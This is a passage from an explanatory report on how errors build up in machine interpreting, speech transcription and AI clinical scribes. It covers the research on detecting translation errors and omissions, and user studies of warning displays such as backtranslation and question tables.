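One Spanish conversation shows both the loss of detail and the way facts can drift:

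| Summary made from | Carlos | Ernesto | Important facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Received no assistance | Has bought a car and is learning to drive | 60% |
| Machine translation of an accurate transcript | Isn't getting much attention | Has bought a car and is taking lessons | 44% |
| Machine translation of a machine transcript | Shows a lack of interest | Is planning to buy a car | 20% |

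Carlos is described at first as someone who got no help, but by the last summary as someone who doesn't care. A relative who read only that summary might be annoyed with him.

The 90% figure is probably too high. Sung and colleagues used a program to decide whether a conversation supported each statement. When they tested it on full conversations with human-labelled statements, it accepted about 60% of the unsupported statements. It was especially likely to miss changes in tense or in who did what, the kinds of change that affected Ernesto and Carlos.

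*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) found much less damage. The scores of meeting summaries hardly varied with the recogniser's accuracy, which the paper attributes to language models' ability to recover from transcription errors. That is plausible for the gist of a meeting, since people tend to repeat their main points, but a deadline or a dose mentioned only once is much harder to recover. Also, only one of the scoring methods the paper analysed tracked transcription errors even moderately, so the others may have missed the damage.

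### Multiplying the losses

Suppose a conversation contains 100 statements that matter. A recogniser preserves 97% of the statements it receives, a translation system 95% and a summarizer 90%. If their failures are independent, the share that survives all three is:

0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83

About 17 statements are lost or changed, although no single system loses more than 10% of those it receives. All three suppliers could truthfully advertise that their systems preserve at least 90% of statements, and the buyer might expect about 90% from the whole chain. If another system then wrote a referral letter from the summary and preserved 95% of the remaining statements, about 79 would survive.

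The failures may not be independent, because a mumbled sentence or a rare drug name may cause trouble at every stage. If each system keeps its usual accuracy, the share that survives could range from 82%, if the losses never overlap, to 90%, if the summarizer would have lost everything the first two systems lost. The 83% estimate is therefore near the bottom of the possible range.

But a system may be less accurate when its input is faulty. A developer may have measured the summarizer's 90% on accurate transcripts. If the summarizer preserves only 80% of what it receives from a bad translation, about 74 of the 100 statements survive. One early mistake can also spoil several statements. If the recogniser gets the name of a medicine wrong, everything the doctor says about the dose and side effects becomes advice about a different drug. Repairs like the one to Forxiga have the opposite effect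 and increase the number of statements that survive.

Errors can also feed back into the system that made them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more mistakes on long tasks when their context contains their earlier mistakes. An interpreting app that uses previous dialogue as context might have this problem. But the evidence comes from simple exercises such as keeping a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappears when models reason before they answer, although live interpreting leaves little time for this.

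Adding a second model to check the first may help less than a buyer expects. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. Exam questions differ considerably from medical notes, but a checker prone to the same mistake as the first model is unlikely to flag it.

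Long chains can change the facts completely and still produce grammatical text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used small language models to translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. French caused much less distortion than Thai, and no real message makes 100 round trips through models this weak. The text was still close to the original after two steps, so the example is better evidence of how errors build up than of how quickly they do so in current products.

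### A claim without its origin

A doctor who reads "denies black stools" in a note can't tell that the patient was answering a question about something else. The claim is there without its provenance, the record of where it came from and how it has changed since. If the note included that record, she could see that the answer came through an interpreter and check the recording, if one exists. Otherwise, she has to trust the sentence or ask the patient again.

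Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that another clinician may copy a signed note, a referral letter may summarize it, and billing codes and other AI tools may depend on it. They offer an argument rather than new data, and clinicians were copying errors between records long before AI scribes. But repeated copying is a particular problem when nobody can see where a claim came from. If a false allergy appears in a visit note, a referral and a discharge letter, it seems to have three sources when it has only one. Correcting the visit note also leaves the error in the other two documents.

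A claim can also lose the reasons behind it. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, describe a hypothetical 34-year-old woman who takes oral contraceptives and develops a blood clot in her lung after a long flight. An AI-written note reduces this to "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation." The note is accurate, but it omits the flight and the contraceptives, which could affect how long she needs treatment and which contraceptive she should use next. Those details may still be elsewhere in her record, but the next clinician would have to know to look for them. Smith and Judeh want reviewers to see the evidence behind each generated statement. One of them works for a clinical documentation company, which has an interest in more review, but checking a statement properly does seem to require knowing what it is based on.

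AI assistants that remember earlier conversations have the same weakness. They extract facts from what the user says, store them as short sentences and use them in later answers. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six such memory systems on long artificial conversations. In one example, the assistant wrongly said that the user's friend Mark had supported her. She replied that it was Joseph, but the system stored the assistant's claim about Mark as a fact about her.

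This happened repeatedly. In the shorter version of the test, the five systems that could be assessed on this stored between 19% and 55% of the claims that the assistant made and the user never confirmed. All six systems also missed many updates, such as a user's report that her health had become worse. The best system, MemOS, missed 37% of updates, and the worst missed 94%. Several of the researchers helped to develop MemOS, which is a reason for some caution about its lead, but it also stored the largest share of unconfirmed claims.

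*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that keeps each claim linked to the passage that supports it. In the researchers' own test with long conversations, it scored 48 out of 100, which is still low but a real improvement on the 41 scored by the best of the five other systems.

Even a claim that was correct when the system stored it can become misleading. An assistant might keep the claim that a medicine is safe for someone but lose the fact that this was before she became pregnant. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested a memory that records what each conclusion depends on, so that the system can recheck it when needed. This was nearly as safe as always checking everything, and in the main test it needed 37% fewer checks. It works only if the system records the reasons for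 its conclusions, and there is pressure to leave them out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that assistants benefit from compact memories, but accountability requires keeping sources and the period for which a claim is valid.

Linking a claim to the transcript also doesn't protect against errors in the transcript itself. *Beyond WER* tested a safeguard that removed important claims from the output unless they came with an exact quotation from the transcript. This made the outputs safer in heavy noise. But if the patient was talking about flights of stairs and the transcript has him stopping after "three or four steps", an exact quotation will support a false claim about his breathlessness. Only the recording or the patient could reveal the error.

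## Can the system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

An interpreting app has both the original and the translation, so it could warn people when the two may not match. Developers can build detectors for this in several ways, and in one test on written text the best detector found serious errors about as well as expert linguists did. Detectors do much worse on omissions and misheard speech. Because serious errors are uncommon, even a fairly accurate detector can raise four false alarms for every real error it catches.

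### Word probabilities and calibration

Models that write text one piece at a time give each piece a probability, as Whisper's decoder does. The simplest warning signal uses these numbers. Software can flag single words with a low probability, or combine all N of them into one confidence score for the sentence, often their geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If four words in a sentence have a probability of 0.95 and a fifth has 0.3, the sentence's score, the geometric mean of these probabilities, is 0.75. If the same doubtful word appears in a 20-word sentence where the other 19 words have a probability of 0.95, the score rises to 0.90. A high score for a long sentence can therefore hide a doubtful word, such as a drug dose.

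A correct word can have a low probability. If "tablets", "pills" and "medicine" would all be correct, the model may split the probability among them, so whichever it picks will look doubtful.

A high probability on a wrong word is more dangerous. If a recogniser drops the "not" from the alcohol instruction, the translation program will probably give "Tome esto con alcohol" a high score. The score is right in a sense, because that is a good translation of the text the program received. The recogniser's probabilities may have been lower where it dropped the word, but the translation program doesn't normally receive them.

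A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the output is right. Of all the sentences that score 90%, nine in ten should be correct. Suppose an app scores 200 sentences:

| Confidence score | Sentences | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 |

The app is overconfident by ten points for the first group and well calibrated for the second. The average gap is five points, but someone who trusts every sentence scored 95% for the first group will accept 15 errors per 100 sentences, when the score implies five.

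A confidence score has to be well calibrated and also separate the wrong sentences from the right ones. If 3% of sentences contain a serious error, an app that scores every sentence 97% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless as a warning because they are all the same.

### Asking for the same output again

Another way to spot likely errors is to run the system several times, with some randomness, and compare the results. If six of ten outputs have "four tablets" and the rest have "ten", the number is doubtful. This works for errors that appear in some runs but not others, as many of Whisper's fabrications did.

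Comparing the outputs of repeated runs doesn't catch errors that the system makes every time, such as always translating "hold the kidney medicine" as "keep taking it". It also raises false alarms unless the comparison ignores harmless changes of wording. Each extra run takes computing power, and time if the runs can't happen in parallel.

### Scores from a separate model

Trained quality estimation uses a separate model that has learned from translations rated by people. A well-known example is CometKiwi, the successor to COMET-QE. It turns the source and the translation into two lists of numbers, s and h. A small network then predicts a quality score from both lists, the differences between them and their products:

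score = f(h, s, |h − s|, h ⊙ s)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item. A related model, xCOMET, also marks the words it predicts to be wrong and labels each error minor, major or critical. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Gemma 3 language model into two versions, one for scoring and one for marking errors.

These checkers have the source, but their scores may depend heavily on fluency. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held with the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which one baseline scored translations without using the source. It agreed with human rankings of translation systems slightly better than CometKiwi, a checker from 2022, at 0.57 against 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5.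 Newer checkers did much better. Still, a checker can apparently match CometKiwi by judging how good the translation sounds, and silent errors can pass such a check because they sound fine.

The training data add to the problem. To train the checker in *HydraQE*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) damaged good translations by cutting a sentence or 30% to 60% of the words, or by replacing about half of the text. They avoided small changes because altering one or two words can either reverse the meaning, as losing a "not" does, or hardly matter, which makes it hard for a program to score the result fairly.

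### Checking a translation against speech

*SpeechQE* (2024) compared two ways of estimating the quality of speech translations. A cascaded checker transcribes the speech and scores the translation against the transcript. An end-to-end checker scores the translation against the audio directly. The SpeechQE model does this by combining a speech encoder with a large language model.

A cascaded checker can miss speech recognition errors if it uses the interpreter's own transcript. If "Don't take this with alcohol" were transcribed as "Do take this with alcohol", the checker would compare that transcript with "Tome esto con alcohol" and find nothing wrong. A second recogniser would help, unless it made the same error.

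Krahn and Fosler-Lussier report results from a 2026 competition on English talks translated into German and Chinese. The measure is Kendall's τ, which compares how the checker and people rank pairs of translations of the same passage. It is the share of pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect agreement.

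| Checker | What it compares with the translation | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| HydraQE | Audio | 0.29 |
| CometKiwi | Accurate transcript | 0.29 |
| SpeechQE | Audio | 0.23 |
| BLASER 2.0 | Audio | 0.19 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.29 means that the checker ranks about 65 pairs in 100 the way people do. An app in a conversation usually has only one translation, so it has to decide whether that translation is good enough rather than rank it against another.

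CometKiwi can also be expected to do worse in a live app, because nobody has an accurate transcript of a conversation in progress. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a related set of talks. CometKiwi's τ fell from 0.35 with human transcripts to 0.29 with automatic ones, which had a word error rate of 24%.

Züfle and colleagues then tested whether the audio checkers use information found only in the audio. For example, "You took the tablets" can be a statement or a question, depending on the speaker's tone. Each item paired a translation that fitted the speaker's tone or gender with one that didn't. BLASER scored the right translation higher 51% to 52% of the time. SpeechQE did so in 31% to 37% of the gender pairs and 20% to 38% of the tone pairs. SpeechQE clearly failed to pick out the right translations, though it didn't necessarily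 score the wrong ones higher, because ties counted as failures.

The researchers conclude that models tend to ignore the audio and concentrate on the translation. They didn't test misheard words, which may be easier to detect than tone. But if a checker makes little use of the audio, it loses its main advantage over one that reads the transcript.

### Translating back and asking questions

Backtranslation converts the translation back into the speaker's language so that she can check it. If a clinician sees "Take this with alcohol" on her screen, she will know that something went wrong. Software can also compare the backtranslation with her original English sentence and produce a score.

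Translating a sentence back into the original language can add an error to a good translation. In Spain, "Está constipado" means that someone has a cold, but a program could easily turn it back into English as "He is constipated." The speaker would then reject a correct translation.

Backtranslation can also hide an error. In the Kansas case, it might well have returned the trooper's original question, because "buscar" can mean "search" as well as "look for". *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) argues that a good translation system is unlikely to mask errors in this way and will at worst add new ones. That is plausible for most errors, but less so when a word is ambiguous in both directions.

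Their own method, AskQE, looks for differences in the facts. A language model lists the facts in the source sentence, and a second program removes any that the sentence doesn't support. The language model then writes questions, on average about three per sentence. Google Translate turns the translation back into the source language, and the language model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. The score is the average similarity, D, of the N pairs of answers:

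AskQE = (1/N) × Σ D(answer from source, answer from backtranslation)

The question "Should I take this with alcohol?" would get "no" from the original alcohol instruction and "yes" from the faulty version. But "What should I avoid taking this with?" could get "alcohol" from both, because the question already assumes the missing "not". In one of the paper's datasets, only 16% of the questions asked whether something was true. Averaging can also understate a serious mistake, since one completely wrong answer out of four still leaves a score of 0.75.

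Ki and colleagues tested AskQE on biomedical texts in which professional translators had marked the errors. It correctly accepted or rejected translations 75.8% of the time, so about one decision in four was wrong. Decisions based on comparing the backtranslation directly with the source were right 68.9% of the time, and those based on xCOMET's score were right 63.8% of the time.

Its scores also changed little with the severity of real errors, from 0.74 for the mildest category to 0.69 for critical ones. The gap was much wider for planted errors, from 0.82 for misspellings to 0.50 for changed meanings. A developer who tests a detector only on planted errors may therefore overestimate how well it works.

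### How well detectors find errors in text

In WMT's 2025 competition, systems had to mark each error in a translation and label it as major or minor. Lavie and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of marks that were right. The best system averaged 13%, compared with 47% for a second human annotator.

The detectors also missed some complete failures, such as translations in the wrong language or script. The organisers looked for translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. Even with the best possible threshold for each detector, the highest F1 score any of them reached for Serbian was 74%, while a second annotator reached 86%. For Icelandic, the best detector beat the annotator, 54% to 46%.

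Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) obtained far better results with newer models in *Beyond Prompts*. They used 600 English-to-Russian translations, each marked by three professional linguists. They took two linguists' marks as the standard and tested the third linguist and the models against it in the same way.

| Who or what marked the errors | Severe errors found | Severe-error marks that were right |
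|---|---|---|
| Three language models combined | 82.0% | 70.6% |
| One language model, one call | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| Third expert linguist | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 33.5% | 36.8% |
| WMT's human annotators | 26.6% | 62.8% |

The last row casts some doubt on the 2025 competition's scores. If its annotators found only about a quarter of the severe errors that experts did, a detector could lose points for marking a real error they had missed. The two sets of results were also scored differently, so the improvement since 2025 is probably smaller than it appears.

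Popov and colleagues give good evidence that a machine can match an expert at finding errors in written English–Russian translations. However, they chose varied and difficult texts, and the experts often disagreed with each other. The models also had the complete text and did not have to answer during a live conversation.

WMT's 2026 competition added a simpler task in which systems only have to decide whether a passage is free of errors (WMT, 2026). This is closer to what an interpreting app needs, because a patient who can't compare the translation with the original has little use for the exact position of a mistake.

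### An omission leaves no word to mark

Most error detectors have to mark specific text as wrong, which makes omissions hard to flag. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) defines the task as returning a set of erroneous phrases, each copied from the translation. In "Tome esto con alcohol" ("Take this with alcohol"), the error is a missing "no", so there is no wrong phrase to copy. One team in the 2025 competition used an empty tag to mark where something was missing, but the model still had to detect the omission first.

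An interface can make missed errors worse. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) showed users a version of xCOMET that displayed "AI did not detect any errors" when it marked nothing in a translation. If xCOMET had missed an omission, that message would be false reassurance, however people responded to it.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion to Fox and colleagues' study of three AI scribes, measured this weakness in clinical notes. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete and accurate note and one copy containing a single error. Some errors removed a fact, such as an allergy, and others added or changed one. An AI judge with access to the consultation transcript scored each note.

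The researchers tested eight versions of the judge, which differed in what they checked, how they answered and whether they answered once or eight times. When the error was added or altered content, the judges scored the faulty note below the matching note without the error in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

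In practice, a judge sees only one note and has no second version to compare it with, which makes the task harder. The best of the judges that gave a score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The yes/no judges that had to check for completeness caught 40% to 42% of the omissions but also flagged about 32% of the complete notes. Changing the threshold didn't help. According to the paper, the judges lack "separability, not calibration", meaning that they don't reliably distinguish notes with omissions from complete ones. The app that gives every sentence 97% has the same problem.

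This is probably because "Is anything missing?" doesn't give the model anything specific to look for. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, because a question like "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" has a definite answer.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that gave a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
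| List the facts and check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in one long call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate checks cost 45 cents a note, about ten times as much as the long call, but they identify the missing fact, while the long call produces only a score. Even the better method missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. Both methods almost always failed when the note still mentioned the fact under another heading, although a careful reader could find it there.

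A score based on how many facts a note covers can miss inventions, because an invented allergy doesn't reduce coverage. When content had been added or altered, the score ranked the faulty note lower in only 66% of pairs. A clinic that uses this score would need a separate check for invented content.

The thresholds also failed on real notes from commercial scribes. The separate checks flagged 22% of notes in which the earlier study had confirmed no error, and the long call flagged 44%. Some of those notes probably did have omissions, because that study applied a strict standard for confirming errors. After the researchers reset the threshold for the long call, the call caught 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5% of the others. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own notes, after having people check enough of them for omissions.

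### Four false alarms for every real one

Suppose 3% of the utterances in a conversation contain a serious translation error. A detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Most people would call that a good detector. In 100 utterances there are three errors, and it catches 2.4 of them on average. It also flags 9.7 of the 97 sound utterances. The chance that an alarm is real is:

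P(error | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.03) / (0.80 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.97) ≈ 0.20

For every 100 utterances, the detector raises about 12 alarms, of which roughly one in five is real, and misses 0.6 serious errors on average. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because the chance of a serious error falls from 3% overall to about 0.7% among the 88 or so utterances that the detector doesn't flag.

The result depends on how common errors are as well as on the detector:

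| Utterances with a serious error | Errors caught | Sound utterances flagged | Alarms per 100 utterances | Alarms that are real | Errors missed per 100 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80% | 10% | 12.1 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 3% | 80% | 2% | 4.3 | 55% | 0.6 |
| 3% | 50% | 2% | 3.4 | 44% | 1.5 |
| 11% | 80% | 10% | 17.7 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 10.7 | 7% | 0.2 |

In Feinberg and colleagues' test, Google Translate's rough error rate per sentence was close to 3% for Spanish and Vietnamese and close to 11% for the other four languages. The same detector's alarms would therefore be right half the time in Burmese or Swahili but only a fifth of the time in Spanish. As interpreting apps improve, a larger share of the alarms will be false unless the detectors improve too.

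Reducing false alarms from 10% to 2% helps a great deal, but it usually requires a stricter threshold, which also misses more errors, as in the third row.

About 71% of the severe-error marks from the detector that matched the expert linguists were right, but it was tested on texts chosen to be difficult. In an ordinary conversation with fewer errors, a smaller share of its marks would be right.

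False alarms also accumulate. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of correct utterances, each independently of the others, the chance that 50 correct utterances raise no alarm is about 0.5%. Nearly every conversation of that length would include false warnings, and people may then stop paying attention to warnings.

### Checking while people are still talking

A detector that works on a finished document may be too slow for a conversation. AskQE has to find the facts, write the questions, translate the output back and answer each question twice. An app could prepare the questions and the first set of answers while the translation is still under way, but the rest has to wait for the output. The fact-by-fact check for clinical notes also needs many steps, and its developers measured the cost but not the delay. LingualAI took almost ten seconds per message without any such check.

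Errors are harder to detect in incomplete sentences. In the earlier German example, the listener hears "I took the tablets" before the speaker reaches "nicht". A checker that scores the first few words has no evidence of an error yet. If it waits for the end of the sentence, the listener has already heard the error, and the checker can only prompt a correction.

Even when the speaker has finished, software may divide the speech in the wrong place. Most quality estimation models are designed for complete, well-separated sentences. To handle this, developers trained COMET-Partial, a version of COMET, on badly divided text, but its τ in the 2026 speech competition was only 0.14, half of CometKiwi's.

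An app can save time by having a model check its own work, but the model may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, so a different model is a better choice. Popov and colleagues found that combining several different models worked better than calling one model several times.

Different models still share some weaknesses. When a Gemini judge replaced the GPT judge in the clinical-note test, it picked out added or altered content in about 95% of pairs but omissions in only 55% to 68%. A second company's model would therefore have missed many of the same omissions.

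Training can also create shared blind spots. HydraQE was trained partly on scores from xCOMET and another automatic checker, so it may repeat their mistakes. Some translation systems are trained to maximize a checker's scores, which may lead them to make errors that the checker misses. When Lavie and colleagues excluded systems that might have been trained this way, COMET-22's agreement with human rankings rose from 0.71 to 0.77.

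For spoken conversation, a checker's input may matter more than which company built it. If the transcript drops the "not" from "Do not take this with alcohol," two excellent models that rely on that transcript will both approve "Tome esto con alcohol." A weaker model that runs its own speech recogniser on the original audio might recover the "not".

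## Which warnings help people who cannot judge the output?

A warning is useful only if people make better decisions with it than without it. This is hard to achieve when people can't read the translation, because they usually can't tell whether the warning is right either. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, museum visitors who knew no Spanish seemed to rely on bad translations because they couldn't assess them. A good display would give people like them a way to do so.

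Four experiments tested displays on people in roughly this position. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked physicians whether they would give a Chinese translation to a patient. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki and colleagues asked English speakers whether Spanish advice about COVID-19 was safe to pass on to a neighbour. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had people write requests for Czech and Estonian websites. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had people choose which sentences of translated French speech to send to a professional.

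| Experiment | Participants | Help on the screen | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehandru and colleagues | 65 physicians with no Chinese | Quality label or backtranslation | Labels raised the overall score, but backtranslation exposed more dangerous errors |
| Ki and colleagues | 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish | Highlights, AI explanation, backtranslation or question table | Most accurate with the question table, least with highlights |
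| Han and colleagues | 45 people with basic to fluent French | Nothing, transcript or highlights | Highlights gave the highest accuracy and the lowest score |
| Zouhar and colleagues | 52 English speakers | Backtranslation, highlights and paraphrases, alone or combined | Backtranslation raised confidence without clearly improving the translations |

### Catching errors or refusing more

Mehandru and colleagues used 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, translated by Google Translate. Bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. The participating physicians first judged all 28 without help. They then judged them again, 30 with a quality label for each translation and 35 with a backtranslation.

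Each time, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two into confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA):

CWA = (1/S) × Σ (± c/5)

S is the number of sentences and c is the confidence rating, counted as positive for a right decision and negative for a wrong one. The score is multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 for someone who is always wrong and fully confident to 100 for someone who is always right and fully confident. Labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. With backtranslation, the average went from 7.9 to 8.6, a change that could easily be due to chance.

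For the most dangerous errors, though, backtranslation worked much better. All of these translations were faulty, so refusing them was the right decision:

| Instruction | Risk to the patient | Refused with backtranslation | Refused with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which epilepsy medicines to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| How often to take two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
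| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels explain much of the gap. They came from a 2021 quality estimation model and had three levels, from "consistent with the source" down to missing significant parts of it. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, the model put two in the top level and five in the middle one, labeled "retains most of the meaning". Both high-risk sentences in the table had that middle label. The epilepsy sentence had the lowest one, and most physicians rejected it. Physicians seem to have followed the labels fairly closely, which worked well when the labels were right.

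Catching more errors doesn't always mean better judgment. Suppose a physician approves 12 of 15 good translations and refuses 5 of 13 bad ones, so 17 of her 28 decisions are right. If backtranslation simply makes her warier, she might approve 8 good ones and refuse 9 bad ones. She would catch four more errors but also refuse four more good translations, so she would still make 17 right decisions.

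Physicians with backtranslation did better than the label group on inadequate translations and worse on adequate ones, and their overall score hardly differed. In the survey afterwards, they rated the confidence they would have using Google Translate in clinical work at only 1.6 out of 5.

General suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because physicians who were suspicious of everything would have refused the sentence about ibuprofen too, and only 31% did. The backtranslations must have exposed some errors and hidden others, and they probably made some good translations look bad. So backtranslation gave physicians information about particular sentences, but there is no good evidence that it made them better overall at telling good translations from bad.

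Being warier may still be the right choice in a hospital. Refusing a good translation causes a delay or requires a call to a translator, while approving a wrong antibiotic schedule could send someone back to the emergency department. The choice is harder if no translator is available, because a refusal may leave the patient with nothing in writing. The participants didn't face that problem, because the researchers told them to assume an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient.

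### Reassurance from backtranslation

Zouhar and colleagues found that backtranslation made people more confident. Each participant saw a web form containing a message, such as a special request to a hotel, and typed it in English for translation. They could reword the English as often as they liked. Native speakers of Czech or Estonian later rated the translations.

Across 2,486 completed tasks, backtranslation raised confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but didn't significantly improve the translations. The display affected people's confidence far more than it affected the quality of their translations. Average confidence was 4.15 when people saw only backtranslation and 2.84 when they saw only highlights, but native speakers rated the two sets of translations 4.24 and 4.13.

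The two experiments don't really conflict. Most of the website translations were good, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, so people were usually right to be reassured by a sensible backtranslation. Nearly half of the Chinese translations were inadequate, so physicians had good reason to be alarmed. A display should raise confidence when translations are good and lower it when they are inadequate. But it also has to do this sentence by sentence, and the evidence on that is poor. The correlation between a person's confidence and the quality of the translation was only 0.14, though it would probably be higher with a wider range of quality, since it is hard to tell good translations from slightly better ones.

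Rewording the English input had mixed effects. One participant typed "I teach my son English", and the Czech version used the word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the error. Another participant replaced "has expired" with "is out of date" in a question about an identity card, and the Czech got worse because the new wording meant the card had become obsolete.

People who reword a message until it translates well may also drift from what they meant to say. In the tasks where participants had considered an earlier complete version and saw only backtranslation, their final translations matched their own English 0.33 points better than the earlier ones did, but the English matched the original request 0.24 points worse. The net gain of 0.10 points wasn't significant. Some of the drift may come from raters who treated any change of wording as a change of meaning.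 Still, if a clinician cuts "unless your doctor has told you otherwise" to get a clean backtranslation, the display won't show her that part of her message is missing.

The highlights marked English words likely to cause errors, so participants could at least read them. The highlights didn't help either, probably because the detector was weak. Its F1 score for wrong words was between 0.14 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paraphrases, made by passing the English through 41 other languages, raised confidence somewhat and if anything made the translations slightly worse.

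### Comparing facts and following verdicts

Ki and colleagues tested newer displays. Their participants judged each of 20 Spanish translations, first alone and then with help. Ten translations were safe to share. The other ten needed a bilingual person to check them, nearly all because they contained a planted critical error, such as an altered or missing fact.

Each person saw one of four displays. The first highlighted Spanish words that xCOMET flagged as errors, coloured by severity. The second gave an explanation from the language model Llama 3, which was prompted to assess the translation in fewer than three sentences. The third showed a backtranslation from Google Translate. The fourth was a table of AskQE's questions, with the answers from the original and the backtranslation side by side. Matching answers were orange and differing answers were blue.

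| Display | Right decisions alone | Right decisions with help | Faulty translations held back | Good translations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 84.8% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 80.5% |
| AI explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 75.3% |
| None (all groups) | 62.1% | – | 50.9% | 73.3% |

People who used the question table had the highest final accuracy, but they were also the most accurate before they saw it. Accuracy rose 11.3 points with backtranslation and 10.6 with the question table. With 18 people per display, there were too few to tell which helped more, and the difference in final accuracy between the two wasn't significant either. The question table did significantly better than the explanations and the highlights.

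Unlike the physicians, these participants did better at both kinds of decision with backtranslation than the average for everyone deciding alone. This is evidence that backtranslation can help people tell accurate translations from inaccurate ones, and not just make them warier. The planted errors may have made this easier, since the unaltered parts came from professional translations and a changed fact would have stood out when the text was translated back into English.

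Participants liked the explanations but didn't benefit much from them. They rated them 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as backtranslation and the question table. But in 13.3% of decisions, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the explanation, compared with 7.8% for the question table and 7.2% for backtranslation. An explanation contains a verdict, and someone who can't read Spanish has little basis for disagreeing with it. A better model would write better explanations, so this result may become outdated sooner than the others.

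The problem with the highlights was that they marked Spanish words the participants couldn't read. One participant complained that the display "doesn't tell me what the meaning of the translation is". Participants also rated highlights worst for mental effort.

Half of the translations in the experiment were faulty by design, far more than most users would meet. Khoong and colleagues found harmful errors at a rate of 8 in 100 in Chinese. At that rate, if people behaved as they did in the experiment, those using the question table would hold back 5.5 of the 8 faulty translations and 14 of the 92 good ones. With explanations, they would hold back 5.4 faulty translations and 27 good ones, slightly more good ones than with no help. People would presumably become less suspicious as they saw fewer errors, but then they might also miss more of them.

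Even with the best display, participants approved almost a third of the faulty translations. That may be tolerable for a notice to a neighbour, but it would be unacceptable where a missed error could endanger someone.

### When highlights lead people to ask for too much

Han and colleagues gave participants a stake in the decision. Participants heard 16 passages of French speech, read Whisper's English translation, and saw a question about each passage. An AI system answered the question from the English text, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Before the system answered, they could replace any sentence with a professional translation.

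Each question was worth up to 12 points. In a four-sentence passage, each replacement took off three points, and a wrong answer took off six. The researchers had chosen 11 passages in which a translation error led the system to a wrong answer and five in which the translation was good enough, so someone who replaced nothing would have got 31% of the answers right. Replacing everything would have made all the answers right but left a score of zero.

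| Help | Answers right | Final score | Score, basic French | Score, intermediate | Score, fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 |

People who saw highlights got the most answers right but earned the fewest points, because they tended to request a professional replacement for any sentence with a highlight in it. Whether accuracy or points matters more depends on how easily people can get help. Requesting too much is a minor fault when an interpreter is already waiting on the phone, but if each request means a twenty-minute wait, people will soon stop asking.

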